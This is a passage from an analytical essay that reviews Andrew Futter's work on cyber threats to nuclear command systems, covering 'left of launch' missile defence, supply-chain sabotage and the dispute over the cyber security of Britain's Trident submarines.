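Futter objected strongly to using cyber attacks as a form of missile defence. In *Arms Control Today*, he explained that the United States would never have enough interceptors for every missile, or the money to build them, so officials wanted to disable some missiles before they left the ground, an approach they called "left of launch". Interceptors are used only after an enemy has fired, but hackers would probably have to break into the enemy's systems well in advance and strike first, which makes it harder to call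 the plan defensive.

China and Russia can see that the United States has too few interceptors to stop their missiles, but they cannot count its hacking tools, so they have to consider that tools meant for North Korea might also work against them. Futter expected Russia to respond by keeping its forces on high alert, and China by building more weapons and perhaps reconsidering its promise not to use them first. He feared that other states would copy the idea and use hacking against America's own computer-dependent forces. China has since expanded its arsenal, but Perry World House describes China's motives as uncertain, so the expansion does not confirm his prediction.

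Futter says less about why the plan is tempting. Any government facing an imminent nuclear attack would want to stop some of the missiles. Gartzke and Lindsay see a dilemma in this, because the secret ability that would limit the damage of a war also makes deterrence more likely to fail.

On 4 March 2017 the *New York Times* reported a secret American cyber campaign against North Korea's missiles. Futter (2019) cites that report in *Managing the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a brief for the European Leadership Network, when he says such operations may explain a series of failed North Korean tests in 2017. However, the report came out too early to cover failures later that year. Lindsay likewise writes only that the United States "may have" interfered. New missiles often fail without interference, and nobody has published proof that hackers caused a particular failure.

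According to Futter, the Trump administration reaffirmed the plan in its 2019 Missile Defense Review. In January 2025, Trump ordered a new missile shield, now called Golden Dome, and again called for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which could include hacking.

Futter expanded his research into a book, *Hacking the Bomb*, which Georgetown University Press published in 2018. In slides for a talk of the same title, he asks whether Stuxnet and the suspected operations against North Korea are making it normal for states to hack each other's nuclear programmes. One slide advertises the book at a discount, so the comments it quotes are favourable. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, called the book "valuable" in *Foreign Affairs* and noted its advice to keep control systems simple and separate. Bruce Blair, whose work Futter had relied on in the RUSI paper, wrote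 that Futter asked all the right questions and answered them as far as current knowledge allowed.

### The recommendations and what became of them

Futter's first recommendation in 2016 was that governments agree on what "cyber" means and which threats matter. Three years later, he still blamed the lack of agreements partly on confusion about the problem. He suggested that it might be better to replace "cyber" with more precise terms, such as "computer network attack".

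He also wanted states to keep nuclear command systems "simple, separate and secure". American systems have become less simple and less separate. Schneider writes that many sensors now serve both nuclear and conventional missions and send data to large shared processing centres. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon is planning AI tools to combine information from satellites, radars and other sources. These tools could help operators recognise a faulty sensor or a false track, but operators who trusted them too much could make new mistakes. Some added complexity may therefore prevent the kind of false alarm that Futter worries about.

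Schneider also gives a reason to doubt the advice to separate nuclear from conventional systems. A network with a few large hubs is easy to control, but an attacker who disables one hub may bring down much of the rest. If the network is also separate from conventional systems, the attacker knows what it is hitting and can be more confident of success. Separation makes an accidental attack on nuclear command less likely, but it can make a deliberate one more tempting when the network relies on a few large hubs. Schneider thinks the design most resistant to hackers is separate but has many small hubs and many routes between them. It is also the least efficient and most expensive design. Futter's advice contains a similar tension, because he asks for both simple systems and "highly redundant" communications, and adding spare links makes a system more complex.

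Futter more tentatively suggested lowering alert levels. His sentence also literally recommends reducing the time it takes to fire a weapon, which must be a slip, since he wants leaders to have longer to discover a mistake. Neither the United States nor Russia has announced that it is taking its missiles off high alert. Perry World House describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence instead of cooperation.

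There has been a little more progress on sharing good practice, mostly outside government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit on whose cyber task force Futter served, promotes "fail-safe reviews". In these reviews, independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear and related systems for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. She argued that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test new technology adequately. AI could make all these assumptions unsafe. In November, NTI reported that its experts and former senior American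 officials had discussed fail-safe measures with Chinese counterparts in Beijing. These talks are close to what Futter had in mind, but former officials cannot commit their government.

Futter's most ambitious proposal was for states to agree not to hack each other's nuclear command systems. In 2019 he found no formal international agreement linking nuclear weapons and cyber capabilities. He suggested a convention against targeting nuclear weapons and the systems around them, though he admitted it would be very difficult to monitor. Lindsay is more sceptical about cyber arms control in general, because hacking depends on deception. Members of such a treaty would in effect be promising not to lie, and a dishonest member could use that promise as cover. Futter's preference for protecting certain targets instead of banning tools makes the rule clearer, but it does not solve this problem.

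Recent diplomacy between the US and China has dealt with human control of AI, not with hacking. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). "SI" is the Trump administration's abbreviation for AI.

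As of December 2026, no publicly known formal agreement specifically bars states from hacking each other's nuclear command systems. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would not be a substitute, because hackers could still feed those humans a false warning.

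## Supply chains and Britain's Trident submarines from 2015 to 2026

Even if governments agreed to stop hacking each other's nuclear command systems, they would still have to worry about equipment tampered with years earlier. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters a component or program during manufacture, delivery, maintenance or updates. In his RUSI paper, Futter treats this as a serious problem for any nuclear-armed state that buys new equipment or replaces old parts.

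### Sabotage before delivery

Futter writes that attackers can physically alter a component so that it fails, or change its code so that it does something its owner does not expect. They can also hide a Trojan, a program that lets them control or destroy the equipment later, when it receives a remote signal or certain conditions are met. Chatham House adds that a doctored computer chip may seem to work normally while it leaks data, so simply testing whether the chip works would not expose the tampering.

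Building its own nuclear systems is an obvious precaution for a state, but it doesn't remove every risk. Futter quotes the security engineer Ross Anderson's advice that "you can't trust a system you didn't build yourself", and adds that home-built systems have bugs and accidents too. Anderson was also warning that somebody can insert a weakness at any point in the chain of tools used to make a system. A government that writes its own missile software may still depend on chips and programming tools made by others.

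Futter writes that states have "almost certainly" built their nuclear command systems in house, but his footnote to that sentence cites experts who told him that some nuclear-armed states rely on foreign hardware and software. Both could be true if governments assemble the systems at home from partly foreign components, in which case building in house offers less protection than the phrase suggests.

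Futter's earliest case is the Farewell Dossier, a CIA operation of the 1980s that fed defective technology to the Soviet Union. Gus Weiss, a White House official involved in the operation, wrote in an intelligence journal in 1996 that doctored chips had ended up in Soviet military equipment. His involvement makes him a good witness that the operation took place, but he was less able to see how much damage it did. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, later claimed that the operation caused a huge gas pipeline explosion in 1982. A KGB veteran denied this, and Futter says the extent of the operation is still disputed. He nevertheless lists it among cases that show it is possible to interfere with nuclear systems, though he cites no evidence that a doctored chip reached a Soviet nuclear weapon or command post.

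In the 1990s, the United States and Israel reportedly altered vacuum pumps intended for Iran's nuclear programme. Futter's source is a book by the journalist David Sanger, so the claim rests on one reporter's account of a secret operation. Futter also mentions that in 2014 Iran's foreign minister accused the West of altering cooling components for the Arak reactor. Iranian officials had reason to blame foreigners for breakdowns, so the accusation alone proves little. Sabotage can also slow a programme by creating doubt, because engineers who find one doctored pump have to check all the others. Futter quotes the journalist Eli Lake, who sees this doubt as a particular benefit because it makes governments wary of buying parts on the black market.

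Private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons, and Chatham House worries that some keep hidden ways into their software to repair it later. A hacker who finds one can use it too. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about break-ins. Chatham House names Lockheed Martin, which makes the Trident missile and suffered a significant attack in 2011, as one of the victims, but does not say that the hackers reached Trident.

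The SolarWinds attack of 2020 showed how far a supply-chain attack could spread. Hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, network-management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The US government later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The victims included the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration, though the department said the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected essential national security work. The attack strongly supports Futter's warning about updates, since the customers installed the code themselves. It is weaker evidence about weapons, whose computers are unlikely to take updates directly from a commercial supplier over the internet.

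### What the RUSI paper says about Britain

The RUSI paper has no chapter on Britain, and its recommendations are for nuclear-armed states in general. It offers three main pieces of evidence about British systems.

Futter discusses "Windows for Submarines", a Microsoft-based system that the Royal Navy finished installing in 2008. He reports that software specialists thought it less secure and less reliable than Linux, which the US Navy chose for its nuclear submarines. The British software runs the command system that crews use for tactical information and torpedoes, but Futter does not show that it controls the Trident missiles.

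He also writes that a data-stealing program called Zeus, discovered in February 2011, was aimed at contractors building Britain's Trident submarines. He seems to have combined two incidents that William Hague, then foreign secretary, described in a speech in Munich that month. Hague said that someone had sent a defence contractor a malicious file disguised as a report on a Trident missile, and that security measures had blocked it. Hague mentioned Zeus only in connection with a different attack, which used emails that appeared to come from the White House.

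Finally, the former official said that the firing chain is safe because it is so outdated. This does not contradict the criticism of Windows, because the firing chain is separate from the submarine's tactical computers. But the official is unnamed, and the remark gives little reassurance about the new submarines that Britain is building.

### Browne's warning and Futter's reply

Futter made his case about British policy in an earlier article responding to Des Browne, the Labour defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, who warned in November 2015 that hackers could make Trident obsolete. In BBC News' *Trident 'could be rendered obsolete by hackers'*, Browne said ministers were obliged to assure Parliament that they had assessed every part of the system against cyber attack and put protections in place. Otherwise, he said, there was "no guarantee" that it would work when a prime minister needed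 it.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former UK Defense Secretary in Trident Cyber Warning*, Browne's evidence included the 2013 US report warning that the United States and its allies could not be confident of withstanding a sophisticated attack. The report gave him good reason to ask for a British assessment, but it did not identify a fault in Trident.

The government replied in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2015) that it would not discuss security arrangements in detail, but could and did safeguard Trident "from any cyber threat". Malcolm Rifkind, a former Conservative defence secretary, told the BBC that nuclear weapons do not need a 100% guarantee of working, because what matters is whether an enemy would dare to bet that they would fail.

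Rifkind's argument works well against an enemy who only suspects that Trident might fail, but less well against one who has secretly sabotaged it and has good reason to think the sabotage succeeded. Gartzke and Lindsay worry about the second situation.

Futter (2016) took up the question in *Is Trident safe from cyber attack?*, published in February, five months before the RUSI paper. Some people had replied to Browne that a submerged submarine is inherently safe because it has no internet connection. Others thought hackers could make the system obsolete before work on its replacement had begun. Futter started from the premise that Trident depends on so many computers and so much code that the government must assume it is vulnerable somewhere.

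The Herald quoted the article at length. Futter pointed out that submarines on patrol still receive radio messages that hackers could in theory attack, including weather updates needed for targeting and short messages from sailors' families. He thought malware would almost certainly get in earlier, while companies were building the submarine, missiles or warheads, or while the submarine was in port for repairs and software updates, so isolation at sea would come too late to keep it out. Because Britain was about to build new submarines, he thought this was the time to protect the supply chain.

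Futter cited reported attempts to hack the US Navy's old submarine radio system, and said "it must be assumed" that hackers had also targeted the British submarine communications centre at Northwood. This step in the article is weak because the assumption, though sensible for those guarding Northwood, is not evidence of an attack.

Futter concluded that nobody could ever call Trident entirely safe, and that a comprehensive assessment was "clearly a must". But he did not think cyber threats necessarily meant that Britain should scrap it. He expected rigorous testing, good security and professional crews to reduce the worst risks, and thought the government would have to manage many of the others. This is reasonable, though an honest assessment might find a weakness too serious to manage, a possibility he allowed for by saying "not necessarily".

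### The dispute over the air gap

In March 2016, Michael Fallon, the defence secretary, said in the Ministry of Defence's *The case for the retention of the UK's independent nuclear deterrent* that Trident submarines "operate in isolation" while deployed and that it was hard to think of a system less susceptible to cyber attack. A week later, a spokesperson said the ministry continually assessed the security of the whole nuclear programme, including against cyber threats. This implied that the assessment Browne and Futter wanted was already under way, but Browne had also wanted ministers to assure Parliament about the results.

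On 18 July 2016 the House of Commons voted by 472 to 117 to replace the four Vanguard submarines, according to UK Parliament's *MPs debate the UK's nuclear deterrent* (2016). The replacements, now called the Dreadnought class, were due to enter service in the early 2030s and operate until at least the 2060s, so a flaw introduced during construction could last for decades.

The argument resumed in May 2017, when the WannaCry malware disrupted hospitals across Britain. In HuffPost UK's *Nuclear Deterrent Safe From Cyber Attacks Which Hit NHS, Says Defence Secretary*, Fallon repeated that the submarines operated in isolation on patrol and said the deterrent was "fully protected". He would not say what software the submarines used.

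About two weeks later, the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank that works for nuclear disarmament, published Abaimov and Ingram's (2017) study of Trident's weaknesses, *Hacking UK Trident*. They accepted that the submarines' networks were not connected to the internet and that this severely limited remote hacking. Like Futter, they argued that malware could still get in before a patrol, and they added that a radio signal might later activate it. Kentish (2017), in the Independent article *UK's nuclear submarines vulnerable to 'catastrophic' cyber attack sparking nuclear conflict*, quoted BASIC as calling official claims that Trident was safe from hacking "patently false and complacent".

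Fallon's statement about isolation was broadly true, but it applied only to submarines on patrol. BASIC had a stronger case against his claim of full protection, because no engineer could guarantee it for such a complex system. The study is less alarming than the headlines about it. Abaimov and Ingram dismissed the idea of a lone teenager starting a nuclear war and thought the main threat came from other states. Their attack scenarios are fictional, and they used only public information and said their conclusions could not be final.

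Chatham House made a similar point in January 2018, saying that submarines are not always submerged and could be breached while docked. It cited the BASIC study, which built on Futter's RUSI paper, so it was not independent confirmation. Unal (2018), in *Cyber Armageddon*, added that an attack on nuclear weapons would require extraordinary abilities that only states have, as well as access to closed networks. These writers all agree on how an attack could happen, but none of them reports malware on a Trident submarine.

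In August 2024, the Daily Telegraph reported that developers in Belarus and Russia had written part of the staff intranet for Rolls-Royce Submarines, which supplies the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. Rolls-Royce had hired a consultancy, WM Reply, which used the foreign developers even though the rules required security-cleared staff in Britain. The newspaper reported fears that the intranet could have exposed the personal details of people working on the submarines, whom a foreign intelligence service might then blackmail. This would be a much slower way to attack a submarine than hacking its controls, but spies who want to get malware onto an air-gapped system need to know who works on it.

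Abaimov and Ingram wanted cyber protection to be the top priority at every stage of building the Dreadnoughts, and warned that this would be expensive and might not succeed. The ministry refuses to discuss details, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it is checking the new submarines' software. Some secrecy is justified, since a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker.

### Why Britain's position is different

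In Britain, a nuclear order comes from the prime minister. A later Chatham House paper on NATO says the order would probably be sent from a bunker under Whitehall, and that Northwood commands the submarines. A transmitter at Skelton, in north-west England, reportedly sends messages by very low frequency radio, which can reach submarines underwater, and a NATO network provides alternative routes.

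The missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. Britain therefore does not depend on launching before incoming missiles land, and a prime minister would have time to discover that a warning was false. The government chose the word "normally" carefully and could shorten the notice in a crisis.

Long notice is much less useful against a disabling attack. If malware prevented a missile from firing, a crew might discover the fault only when they tried to launch, or during a check shortly before. BASIC's *The impact of cyber vulnerability* also considered a disabling attack a greater danger than an unauthorised launch. It claimed a "high probability" that malicious code would prevent a launch at a critical moment, which is a much stronger claim than the public evidence supports.

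Britain relies on four nuclear-armed submarines of a single class and usually has only one or two at sea, while the United States also has bombers and land-based missiles. An attacker might need to disable just one British submarine to stop an immediate response. A flaw in software that all four share could affect the whole force.

Each submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling its commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. Cutting the radio links would therefore not necessarily prevent retaliation. It might, however, lead a commander to mistake a communications failure for the destruction of the government, though the checks that commanders make are secret. The letters would not help if the missiles did not work.

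Britain draws its American Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, which services them in Georgia, so British inspectors cannot secure the whole supply chain by themselves. Datoo (2017), a BASIC researcher, noted that much of the design and maintenance of Trident's hardware takes place abroad or in private companies that are not explicitly accountable for its cyber security. Sharing the missiles also benefits Britain, because the US Navy depends on them too and has a strong reason to protect them. Chatham House says the missiles are believed to navigate by the stars and their own instruments, so false satellite navigation signals should not send them off course.

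Officials have a stronger case when they say the submarines are hard to find. John Aitken, a retired Royal Navy commodore who works for the defence company Thales, called the invulnerability of the Vanguard class "absolutely unchallenged" in evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on Undersea Activity* (2026). He was referring to the submarines' ability to hide at sea. Datoo had warned that malware might reveal a submarine's position, which a quiet engine would not prevent.

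### Nuclear policy after the Trident vote

A former senior British official told Futter that nuclear weapons had a limited role in deterring cyber attacks, but added "never say never". He could imagine using them if that were a proportionate response to an attack whose source Britain had confirmed. Fallon was vaguer in public, saying that an online attack could bring a response from "any domain", including air, land and sea, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2017).

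Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 2021 the government changed the wording of this policy in its Integrated Review, reserving the right to reconsider the promise if weapons of mass destruction, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made it necessary. The Guardian reported that Britain could use Trident to counter a cyber attack. In RUSI's *Defence review* (2021), Tom Plant, a director at the think tank, saw the change as a sign that the government thought new technologies might one day rival existing weapons of mass destruction.

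The headline overstated the policy. That passage of the review did not mention cyber attacks, and it reserved the right to reconsider a promise rather than to retaliate automatically. The change also matters little for Russia and China, the states most often suspected of having the skill to sabotage Trident. The promise never covered them because they have nuclear weapons.

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 confirmed the Dreadnought programme and proposed a new military command for cyber and electromagnetic operations. Later that month, the government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied aircraft can carry American nuclear bombs. The aircraft would give Britain a second way to deliver nuclear weapons, but it could not use those bombs without American permission. They would also do little to reduce Britain's reliance on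 American suppliers, since Lockheed Martin makes both the F-35A and the Trident missile.
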